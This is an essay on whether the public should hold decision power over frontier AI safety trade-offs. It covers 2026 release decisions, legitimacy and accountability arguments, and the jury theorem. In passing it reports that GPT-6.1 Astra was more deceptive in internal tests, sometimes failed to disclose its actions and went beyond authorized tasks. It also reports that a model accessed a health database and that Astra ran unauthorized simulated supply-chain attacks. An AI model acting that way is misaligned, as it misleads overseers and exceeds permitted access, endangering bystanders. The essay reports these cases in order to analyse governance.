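# Should the public have decision power over frontier AI safety? Democratic legitimacy and the causal benefits of participation

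## Safety trade-offs, and what it means to give the public power over them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies regularly face safety trade-offs, which are choices between lowering the risk of harm and gaining something else, such as speed, revenue or usefulness. A few governments have passed laws on frontier AI, but within those laws each developer mostly follows its own risk tolerance, the level of risk it considers acceptable in return for the expected benefits.

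Much of the possible harm would fall on people who have no part in the decision. Democratic theory offers several arguments for giving people a say over power that affects them. Philosophers developed most of these arguments with states in mind, and a company differs from a state because it has owners and its customers can leave. The arguments might still apply to AI companies, mainly because bystanders cannot opt out of harms such as cyberattacks. How much public power the arguments would justify depends on what the public would be deciding.

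### Three decisions in 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stricter safeguards before going further. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not provide those safeguards. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) justified the change by saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one firm alone might be unable to build the safeguards for later models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid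 slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The promise had been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause that, by the policy's second version, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Williams and Freund still think the change makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators.

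Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, make the final decision on deployment. The Board approves changes to the policy in consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company commits to delay only in specified circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a very capable model, though it would "strongly consider" a pause in others. In February, it gained room to keep pace with its rivals and, by its own account, to continue its safety research. The risks that the policy covers include existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, so nearly everyone bears them.

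OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after identifying that the model had a dangerous skill. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 1, announced that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk rules. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra broadly but limited access to its strongest cyber tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever deployed broadly. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), when an action is flagged, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, while a task sent through the programming interface stops.

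OpenAI made this decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards. The company gained a product to sell and its users gained a more capable assistant. The risk fell on anyone who runs or depends on a computer system that a misused or misbehaving copy of the model could break into, many of whom are not customers. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that an experimental OpenAI model had already accessed an Australian health system database.

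At the end of the same month, OpenAI instead shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Rai's report. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between a model that persists when a task gets hard and one that reliably stays within its limits. Shelving the model meant giving up a launch on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and left customers without the more persistent assistant, but it made everyone who would have been exposed to the model's errors somewhat safer.

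Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that Jain described the bar for released models as "extremely high". OpenAI sets that bar, and the September decision does not stop it from setting a lower one next time. OpenAI made both the risky choice and the cautious one on its own authority, within one month.

### How large the risk is, and how much is acceptable

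Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico in an interview on October 4, 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", in the wording of Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things*. He expected people to do orders of magnitude more good than harm with AI. He would therefore refuse a deal that prevented every major hack and scam but left the technology with a single laboratory that handed out the benefits.

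Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois quickly objected that Altman should not be deciding for humanity which bad things it has to accept. Senator Bernie Sanders asked which bad things he meant, suggesting possibilities ranging from lost jobs to mass extinction (Cybernews, *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash*). On October 12, Austin (2026) similarly complained in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make this choice, and that the accord AI companies signed at the White House in late September is a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves.

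Accounts of the interview differ on Altman's view of catastrophic risks and loss of control. *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he rejected them as acceptable trade-offs. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future*, he seems not to believe in such risks. The first view would be about how much risk he would tolerate and the second about how much there is, so a person can hold either without the other.

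Risk managers separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual stages. In risk analysis, an organization estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In risk evaluation, it compares the result with criteria it has already set and decides whether to accept the risk or reduce it further.

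The analysis of Astra covers what the model can break into, how often it would try without permission, and how well the safeguards hold. The UK government's AI Security Institute supplied some of the evidence. According to Mint, the institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains, though only in simulation. Suppose two people accept an estimate that releasing Astra adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that closes a regional hospital network for a week. A programmer who will use the model every day may think the release is worth that risk, while a dialysis patient in the region may not. Further tests would not settle their disagreement, because neither is mistaken about the model.

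A developer's technical staff are well placed to make the estimate, but it is much less clear why their skill should entitle them to weigh the programmer's convenience against the danger to the patient. A case for public power has to rest on this doubt about entitlement, and it can do so without claiming that ordinary people are good at testing models.

In practice, the estimate also involves value judgments. Someone has to choose which harms to look for. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it removed radiological and nuclear risks from the list, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new text. Someone also has to choose a baseline. Anthropic's policy allows "marginal risk" arguments, which measure the danger of its own models against the danger that rivals' models already pose, even though bystanders face the total danger. The Board and the Trust must approve any Risk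 Report that relies heavily on such an argument.

Developers also have to decide what to do when safety tests are inconclusive. Anthropic describes this problem for biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, but another company could have treated the same results as permission to go ahead. If the public is to set the risk tolerance, it also needs some control over how developers act on inconclusive results, or a developer can gradually undo the public's decision through the assumptions it makes.

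### Public power and wider access

Altman presented his position as the democratic one. The technology "has to be democratized and put into people's hands", he said in the same interview, according to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026). Whether that amounts to public power depends on what "democratized" means, and the word has at least four uses in the AI industry, which Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separated:

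- democratizing use, which means making AI systems easy for many people to use;
- democratizing development, which means helping more people to build or modify them;
- democratizing profits, which means spreading the money that AI companies earn;
- democratizing governance, which means spreading influence over decisions about how people use, develop and share AI.

Altman's remark is about using AI. Access does have real value, and Seger and colleagues note that it lets people far from a doctor get medical advice and helps developers learn about flaws their own staff would never have encountered. Altman is also reasonably worried about the concentrated power of a single laboratory that hands out benefits as it sees fit. But access gives people control only over their own use of a model, not over what other people, or the model itself, may do to them. The dialysis patient can have a ChatGPT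 account and still have no say in whether OpenAI releases a model that can attack hospitals.

Giving more people access to AI can also conflict with giving the public power over it. Seger and colleagues mention AI tools for drug discovery, which are mostly useful to a small group of researchers but which others could use to design toxins. If the public could decide, it might restrict these tools to licensed users and ask that everyone benefit from the medicines. It might equally have demanded the limits that OpenAI placed on Astra's cyber features, or tighter ones. Because of such conflicts, Seger and colleagues hold that the other senses of democratisation take their value from democratic governance, so spreading access is democratic when the people it affects would choose it through a fair process.

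### Degrees of public power

"Influence" over governance can mean anything from a press release to a referendum. The differences are clearer when we compare forms of influence over the same decision, such as the release of GPT-6 Astra. A panel of the public could have considered that release. The panel might be a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations or decisions.

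| Degree of power | What happens before the release | What follows if the panel says no |
|---|---|---|
| Information | OpenAI publishes its findings on the risk and its safeguards | Nothing, unless OpenAI has a change of heart |
| Consultation | OpenAI asks the panel how much cyber risk it would accept | OpenAI may set the answer aside |
| Advice with a duty to reply | The panel makes recommendations | OpenAI may still release Astra, after publishing its reasons |
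| Veto | OpenAI seeks the panel's agreement | Astra stays unreleased, and OpenAI may come back with better terms |
| Binding decision | The panel chooses between a full release, a restricted one and none | OpenAI carries out the panel's choice |

Decision power is the authority to settle a question or block an answer, so that a different verdict would produce a different outcome. A veto is its minimum form. Consultation is only advisory input, and so is advice that the decision-maker must reply to, because the decision-maker may set either aside. Advisory input can still change what a developer does by persuading or embarrassing it, but the developer chooses whether to act on it.

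In September OpenAI gave the public information, most of it within days of the release. Developers have also run consultations, but on other questions. Anthropic's policy includes something a little like advice with a duty to reply. In certain cases, outside reviewers read a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their disagreements and recommendations, but the company makes the decision. Those reviewers are specialists in AI evaluation, so experts advise on the decision and the public can read their advice.

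A veto can only make decisions more cautious. A panel with a veto could have stopped GPT-6 Astra, but it would have had no role in the case of GPT-6.1, which OpenAI withdrew on its own. A panel with binding decision power could in principle have ordered the release of GPT-6.1 because it judged the model useful enough to justify its occasional overstepping. People who want the public to hold power over AI risk need to decide whether that power should include ordering releases or be limited to a veto.

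It also matters whether the public rules on single releases or on the standard that releases have to meet. Anthropic's decision in February was about the standard, since it changed the conditions under which the company would stop. A public body could set the standard once, for instance by stating which protections a model at the Critical level must have, and leave evaluators to judge whether a given model has them. This would match the division between whether a risk is acceptable and how large it is, though that division is imperfect in the ways already described.

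Giving the public decision power also requires deciding who counts as the public. Seger and colleagues note that existing democratic institutions work within national borders. An American company's model can cause harm in Australia, however, so a vote by Americans would give decision power to only some of the people at risk.

### What an argument for public power has to show

An instrumental argument justifies democracy by its results. Applied to Astra, the argument might be that a company facing a veto would build better safeguards before asking for approval. An intrinsic argument holds that democracy is justified whatever its results, for example because it treats people as equals. On this view, OpenAI wrongs the people it exposes to risk when it decides without giving them a say, even if it chooses exactly the safeguards they would have chosen.

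If companies under public control turned out to be no safer, the instrumental argument about safeguards would fail, but the intrinsic argument would survive because it rests on a moral claim. The intrinsic argument still supports only arrangements that have the feature it values. If that feature is equality in the decision, a panel that OpenAI is free to ignore would hardly provide it.

An instrumental argument also has to show that no easier method would achieve the same result. Suppose a careful research team inside OpenAI could work out the risk tolerance a panel would have chosen. Then wanting a better-judged risk tolerance would be a reason to fund the team, but not a reason for a veto. A causal benefit, by contrast, is a good effect that occurs only because people actually take part or hold power. The more of democracy's advantages are causal benefits, the harder democracy is to replace.

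Legitimacy is the moral right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has this right, which surveys and experiments can measure. A decision-maker can have one without the other. People who trust a company's brand may believe it has a right that it lacks, and the losers of a fair vote may be sure that somebody cheated. Seger and colleagues describe legitimacy as a state of acceptance that the process was fair and well considered, which is closer to perceived legitimacy. Pritzker's objection to Altman was about the right itself, so it would have applied even if polls had found most Americans happy to leave the choice to OpenAI.

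Finally, an actual verdict differs from a hypothetical one. Altman's claim about what the world *should* accept is a claim about what people have reason to agree to. Austin replies that most people would be unwilling to make this trade if they had any say. Both claims resemble hypothetical consent, the claim that people would agree to something under stated conditions although nobody has asked them. A simulated public, which is a computer model (usually a language model) that predicts what people would say or decide, can turn such a claim into a definite forecast, but the people themselves have still not given a verdict.

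Polls come closer to a public verdict on the release. Austin cites polling in which 57 percent of Americans supported immediate federal regulation, 63 percent supported a pause in AI development and data center construction while safeguards catch up, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if progress is slower. These results count against any suggestion that the public already shares Altman's view of the bargain. But the 63 percent figure combines AI development with data center construction, and none of the three figures measures whether people thought the restrictions on Astra were enough. An actual verdict would have required putting that question to people who knew what OpenAI had found, and it would have carried decision power only if OpenAI had been bound to act on it.

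## Accountability: why a developer would choose differently if the public could stop it

One instrumental argument for public power concerns incentives. A developer that releases a model early keeps much of the gain, while an accident would mostly hurt other people. Even if the developer estimates the risk correctly, it will tend to accept more of it than those people would. If they can block the release, or make the developer pay heavily for a harmful one, it has to take their losses into account. The argument does not assume that the developer is malicious or that the public knows much about AI.

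### A worked example

Suppose a developer can release a model now or wait, with the following invented figures. Releasing now earns the developer $4 billion and gives everyone else $10 billion in benefits, such as cheaper software. It also adds some chance of an accident that would cost the developer $1 trillion, its entire value, and everyone else $20 trillion. For simplicity, waiting brings neither gain nor loss.

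The developer gains on average if the added chance of an accident, multiplied by $1 trillion, is less than $4 billion, so it will accept any added chance below 1 in 250. Everyone else gains on average only if the same chance, multiplied by $20 trillion, is less than $10 billion, so their limit is 1 in 2,000.

| Added chance of an accident | Developer's expected result | Everyone else's expected result | Who gains from early release |
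|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | Loses $1 billion | Loses $90 billion | Nobody |
| 1 in 1,000 | Gains $3 billion | Loses $10 billion | Only the developer |
| 1 in 4,000 | Gains $3.75 billion | Gains $5 billion | Both |

At 1 in 1,000, the developer wants to go ahead, but everyone else would be better off if it waited. The release lowers total expected value by $7 billion, and the developer could agree with every number in the table and still choose to release.

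The conflict remains even if the developer promises to set a limit. In May 2024, 16 AI companies pledged at a summit in Seoul to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The pledge stresses input from a range of trusted actors, but it is voluntary, and the developer in the example could still define its threshold as 1 in 250.

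Suppose that a public body has a veto, and that a $2 billion safeguard would cut the chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. Without the veto, the developer would not buy the safeguard, because it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $750 million. With the veto, the developer can no longer release the model unprotected. It buys the safeguard because it still expects to clear $1.75 billion, whereas not releasing the model would earn it nothing. Everyone else goes from an expected loss of $10 billion to an expected gain of $5 billion.

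The public body may never have to use its veto, but the developer has to believe that it would, and that its decision depends on the risk. If the body would refuse every release, or approve every one, a safeguard would be a waste of money for the developer because it wouldn't change the decision. The body therefore needs good evidence about whether safeguards work, which is hard to get for rare accidents. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range rather than a clear threshold.

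A veto that the developer can take back is not credible either. Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause because its own Board could change the policy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a step beyond a binding decision, in which the company commits to starting the public process automatically under set conditions, such as the planned deployment of a new model. The automatic start matters because a developer that chooses when to ask the public will be tempted not to ask about the releases where their interests differ most.

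Even when it works, the veto can block a choice that would bring a net gain. At a risk of 1 in 1,800, everyone else would lose about $1.1 billion in expectation while the developer would gain about $3.4 billion. A public body that considered only the public's interests would refuse. The developer could persuade it by sharing some of the gain, for instance by paying into a public fund, though in practice the two sides might fail to agree on an amount.

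A more serious objection is that the developer in the example cares only about its own money. Real companies employ people with consciences, who would also have to live through the accident. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, a developer would hold back without a veto if it gave other people's net losses a bit more than 30 percent of the weight it gives its own gains. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no outside body could have forced it to. The more reliable this kind of restraint is, the less a veto adds. But outsiders have trouble judging how reliable it is, and there is reason to think competition weakens it, since the Anthropic executive who defended the February change pointed to competitors.

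### Mill on Parliament and Sen on famine

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made this argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he held that people's interests are safe only when they can defend them themselves. His example was the British Parliament, where hardly any member ever looked at a strike as a worker would. Mill thought that even well-meaning rulers overlook the interests of people who are absent. The same applies to well-meaning AI developers. An engineer in San Francisco might never think to ask how long a rural hospital can run without its computers.

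The economist Amartya Sen applied the argument to famine, most famously in *Development as Freedom* (1999). He observed that no substantial famine had occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. India suffered famines under British rule, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed at least two million people, but none on that scale after independence. In China, tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961 while the government kept the policies that had caused it. Sen argued that governments can prevent famines cheaply if they try, but that rulers do not go hungry in a famine. Elections give them a reason to act because voters can remove them for letting people starve, and a free press tells both rulers and voters when a famine has begun.

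Sen's rulers are in much the same position as the developer in the example, because they decide while others bear the loss. But the pattern he found does not prove that democracy prevents famine. Democracies also tend to be richer, and critics have pointed to deadly food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen conceded that Indian democracy had a much worse record against everyday malnutrition than against famine, which attracts more attention. Famines also develop over months, so a government can wait for the first reports and still save most people, whereas a cyberattack by an AI model might be over before anyone could react.

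### What happened when more people's votes counted

Better causal evidence comes from cases where a group's power changed for reasons unrelated to the outcome. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) studies one such case in Brazil. Until 1994, Brazilians voted for state legislators by writing a name or a five-digit number on a paper ballot, although 23 percent of adults could not read or write a simple note. Very many ballots were left blank or filled in wrongly, and these did not count. The electoral authority then introduced voting machines that showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed a wrong number. It mainly wanted to make the count faster and cheaper, and the head designer called the drop in spoiled votes a surprise.

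There were too few machines for the whole country in 1998, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above this cutoff with those just below it, which should otherwise have been similar. The machines reduced uncounted votes for state legislatures by more than 10 percent of turnout, and the effect was larger where more people were illiterate.

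To find out whether this changed policy, Fujiwara compared states that adopted the machines at different times. States with many voters in large municipalities made most of the change in 1998, and states with many voters in small ones made it in 2002, when the remaining municipalities had the machines. Spending and health improved first in the early states and then in the late ones, as expected if the additional votes mattered. Giving roughly a tenth of voters an effective vote raised state health spending by 34 percent over eight years. Among less educated mothers, the share with more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of low-weight births fell by half a percentage point, or about 7 percent of the average. More educated mothers, whose votes had counted all along, saw no such improvement.

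According to *Free or fair elections*, another study of the machines' introduction, they also prevented officials from adding votes during the count but made voting twice relatively more attractive. Some of the effect that Fujiwara measured might therefore come from a more honest count rather than from newly effective voters. But politicians who can no longer rig the count also have more reason to fear voters.

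Brazilian politicians spent more on prenatal care once poor mothers could vote them out, though they presumably already knew the care was useful. This supports a central step in the argument about developers, which is that people get more from a decision-maker when they can punish it. It is weaker evidence about rare accidents, because families notice within months whether they can see a doctor. Fujiwara also notes that the wider evidence on whether democracy shifts policy towards the poor is mixed, with some studies finding no difference between democracies and autocracies.

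Women's suffrage in the United States is a closer parallel to safety, because the spending that followed went toward preventing disease. States gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, used these dates to look for sudden changes in legislators' votes, public spending and child deaths. Legislators changed their votes immediately, and local governments spent much more on public health. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), drawing on Miller and an earlier study, put the rise in health spending at 36 percent. The money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year.

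Scientists had already discovered how bacteria spread disease, but the political will to use that knowledge was lacking. A developer that knows about a $2 billion safeguard and does not buy it is in a similar position. But so many children were dying that parents could see the problem and, later, the improvement. Women had also led campaigns for household hygiene before they could vote, so they knew what to ask for. The public has no comparable experience of AI catastrophes and would have to rely more on experts.

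Both studies are about giving more people a say over governments, so they don't test what happens when outsiders gain a veto over a company. A company might respond by moving abroad or spending less on research.

Such responses reflect a broader worry that public control would slow progress and leave everyone poorer. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) offers some reassurance. The study followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. Countries often democratize during a slump, which makes simple before-and-after comparisons misleading, so the study accounted for each country's earlier growth. A country that became a democracy had about 20 percent higher GDP per person after 25 years than it would have had otherwise. Two other methods, one of which relied on regional waves of democratization, gave similar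 results. Acemoglu and colleagues are less sure about the reasons, but the data suggest that democracies invest more, provide better schooling and health care, and have less unrest.

This evidence on national growth counts against the view that giving the public power generally harms the economy, but it is weak evidence about whether a veto over AI releases would be worth the delay. The democracies in the study differ from autocracies in many ways, including elections, limits on the executive and civil rights, and countries such as the United States already have all of these. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) distinguishes the claim that people are typically better off when they have a say from the claim that they would be better off in a particular case, and evidence on national growth can support only the first.

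### Accidents that never happen

Whether or not a developer buys the safeguard, the public will usually see no accident. A developer that made a hundred releases, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, would have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding one altogether. Its record would then look as good as a careful rival's, and it would have earned more money.

US voters seem to have treated politicians in this way. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in roughly 3,100 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party did better where the government had paid out more disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.8 percentage points to the party's share of a county's vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect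 on votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. Government spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

The title attributes the result to myopia, but simple impatience does not fit the data very well. Voters were no more responsive to preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Relief spending gained votes only when it went directly to individuals, and not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. This weakens the accountability argument, because safety is also a shared good, while each user receives a new AI model directly and can enjoy it at once. Politicians who answered to such voters might push a developer to release sooner.

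Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Increasing spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing spending on relief, even though respondents were told that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for it. The researchers again found strong support for putting prevention first in a second survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent.

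People may be more farsighted in a survey than in a voting booth, and the respondents were not a random sample of the population, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to natural disaster prevention before voters at general elections. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums over a similar period. Eleven measures is a small number, and legislators probably chose times when they expected to win, though the same is true of the timing of most referendums.

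The two sets of findings are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely find out who provided it, which Gilens and colleagues consider a likely explanation. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while few people hear about a repaired levee. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention, which would give legislators little reason to advertise their prevention work.

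For AI, this means that the timing of the public's decision matters. If people can only punish a developer or a government after the fact, they have to notice missing precautions, usually before anyone has been hurt. If they decide before the release, or vote on the safety standard, someone has to show them the precaution and its cost, as a ballot measure does. The evidence therefore supports a veto before release more than elections or boycotts afterwards. A veto could also prevent a catastrophe, which punishing the company responsible cannot undo. People may still misjudge the risk when asked, and the risks of language models are harder to judge than those of dams.

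Publicity could make punishment after the fact work a little better. Near misses, such as an OpenAI model's access to an Australian health database, show people what a precaution might have prevented. Inspectors could also publish what each developer does to prevent accidents, so that people can tell a careful company from a lucky one.

### Liability, insurance and markets

Several alternatives to a public veto might have the same effect. Courts, insurers, customers and investors can all make a company pay for the harm it does, and Steingrüber and Baum point out that rule by experts might bring the same benefits as democratic control.

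Liability would work well if the developer could pay. In the worked example, a developer that had to compensate everyone in full would face a loss of $21 trillion and would release the model only if the risk were below 1 in 5,250. This limit is stricter than the public's own limit of 1 in 2,000 because the developer would bear all of the public's losses without receiving the public's $10 billion in benefits.

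But the accident would already cost the developer its entire value of $1 trillion. The prospect of a court ordering it to pay another $20 trillion would not change its decision, because it would have nothing left to lose. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and limited liability normally protects its shareholders' other property too. The developer's limit therefore stays at 1 in 250. It would fall to 1 in 2,000 only if the developer stood to lose $8 trillion, eight times its value.

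Liability is much more likely to deter smaller accidents. If a company worth $1 trillion releases a faulty model that does $200 million of damage to its customers, it can easily pay, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a reason to be careful. Victims still need to prove which model caused the damage, which is difficult if, say, criminals used it to break into a hospital and covered their tracks. Even so, accountability is a much weaker argument for a public veto over ordinary product faults than over catastrophic risks.

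Compulsory insurance would deal with part of the problem by making the developer pay before anything goes wrong. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, an insurer would have to charge at least $20 billion to cover the harm to others, so the developer would abandon a release that earns it only $4 billion. A safeguard that reduced the risk to 1 in 4,000 would cut the premium by $15 billion. Insurance would thus reward prevention even if the accident never happened, which US voters failed to do in Healy and Malhotra's study.

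However, no insurer could pay out $20 trillion. One that sold such a policy would also be relying on bankruptcy to limit its losses, so it might charge too little. The United States faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must buy insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, but the law caps their liability. A similar scheme for AI would give developers some reason to be careful, but other people would still bear any losses above the cap.

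Customers can leave a company they consider reckless, but this works best when the product harms the people who buy it and they can tell. A hospital patient who could be harmed by an AI model but has never paid for one has no purchase to withhold. Even a worried customer has little reason to leave, because she would lose the product's benefits while barely changing the risk to anyone. If a million worried customers reason this way, they all stay, and the company sees no sign of their concern.

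Investors have more influence over a company than its customers do, but in the example they want the release. They share the $3 billion expected gain, and they can lose no more than the $1 trillion that the developer already takes into account. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy is a partial exception, since a $20 trillion accident would ruin much of the rest of its portfolio. It would have a financial reason to demand caution, though only about damage that lowers the value of its holdings, and it would need enough votes to defeat shareholders who had invested mostly in AI.

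Expert regulators with the power to block releases could apply the 1 in 2,000 limit just as well as a panel of citizens, and would probably be better at checking the developer's figures. They may not keep to that limit, though, because the company that wants a looser one talks to them every week and the people at risk do not. Brazil's state governments already ran health services before the voting machines arrived, but they spent much more on those services after poor people's votes began to count. If regulators respond to pressure in a similar way, the public needs some power over the people who appoint them, but does not necessarily need to vote on each model.

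## Whether the public would judge safety trade-offs well

A veto gives a developer a reason to buy safeguards, but the people who hold it can use it badly. In the release example, everyone other than the developer gains on average if the added chance of an accident is below 1 in 2,000. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, releasing the model would bring them $10 billion in benefits at an expected cost of $2 billion. But if they believe the chance is ten times higher, they expect a cost of $20 billion and block a release that would have left them $8 billion better off on average. The developer also loses $3.9 billion.

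The public needs only a rough idea of the risk to avoid this mistake. An estimate of 1 in 3,000 would be more than three times too high but would still lead to the right decision, because it is below the limit. Mistakes are more likely when the true risk is close to the limit, but they also do less harm there because the gains and losses are nearly equal.

The value of a veto depends heavily on how well the public judges risk, though even people with poor judgment may be better off with a veto than without one. Suppose a developer could release two models, one with a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one with a risk of 1 in 1,000. If it is free to choose, it will release both, and everyone else will gain $8 billion from the safer model and lose $10 billion from the riskier one. A public that blocks both out of fear avoids this net loss of $2 billion, but it costs the developer $6.9 billion, leaving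 the two sides together $4.9 billion worse off than with no veto. A public that could tell the two models apart would approve only the safer one and keep the $8 billion.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a large group can judge well even if its members do only slightly better than a coin toss. His jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is more than half, and that errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

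If 101 people vote independently and each is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the figure is over 99.9 percent. But if each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 16 percent of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

Independence is the harder assumption to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who vote in secret and never talk to each other can still make the same errors, because they rely on the same evidence and have learned to think about it in the same way. In each row of this invented example, a voter is right 55 percent of the time on average.

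| How often the shared evidence misleads people | Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of a million is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, and errors are independent | 55% | 84% | Almost 100% |
| One time in five | 65% normally, 15% when misled | 80% | 80% |
| Three times in five | 77.5% normally, 40% when misled | 41% | 40% |

A very large group is right roughly as often as its evidence points to the right answer. If the evidence misleads people one time in five, a million voters are no more likely to be right than 101. If it misleads them three times in five, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter.

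Voters on an AI release would share nearly all their evidence. Most of what outsiders know about GPT-6 Astra's safeguards comes from OpenAI, so if the company had missed a way around them, voters who relied on its report would miss it too. In that case, a second team of testers would improve the vote more than another million voters would.

Steingrüber and Baum raise the further problem that experts can form a jury too. Eleven independent experts who are each right 70 percent of the time reach a correct majority decision about 92 percent of the time. Matching them would take about 200 independent citizens who are each right 55 percent of the time. A whole electorate could still be more accurate because of its size, but only if its errors were independent. Experts share errors as well, since they often attended the same universities and use the same tests, so this comparison overstates their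 accuracy. Even so, the Condorcet jury theorem gives no general reason to prefer the public.

The theorem also applies only if there is a correct answer for voters to find. There is one to whether releasing Astra makes attacks on hospitals more likely, but it is less clear that there is one to how much danger to a dialysis patient a programmer's convenience is worth. Steingrüber and Baum point out that people often favor democratic control of AI because nobody can be sure of the moral truth, or even that there is one, which is hard to reconcile with claiming that voters tend to find it. One reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the standard need not be an eternal truth. It could be something a society has already settled, as long as it exists before the vote. But this doesn't help much if people are still arguing about the standard. The theorem therefore applies best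 to estimating the risk, which is also the question experts have the strongest claim to decide.

### Diversity and ignorance

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends the public's judgment in a different way in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which simulated problem solvers search for the best of many solutions. Each solver has a few rules of its own for moving from one solution to the next and gets stuck when none of them leads to an improvement. In a group, another solver can take over from that point. Hong and Page found that a group picked at random from a large pool often beat a group of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tended to use similar rules and got stuck in the same places.

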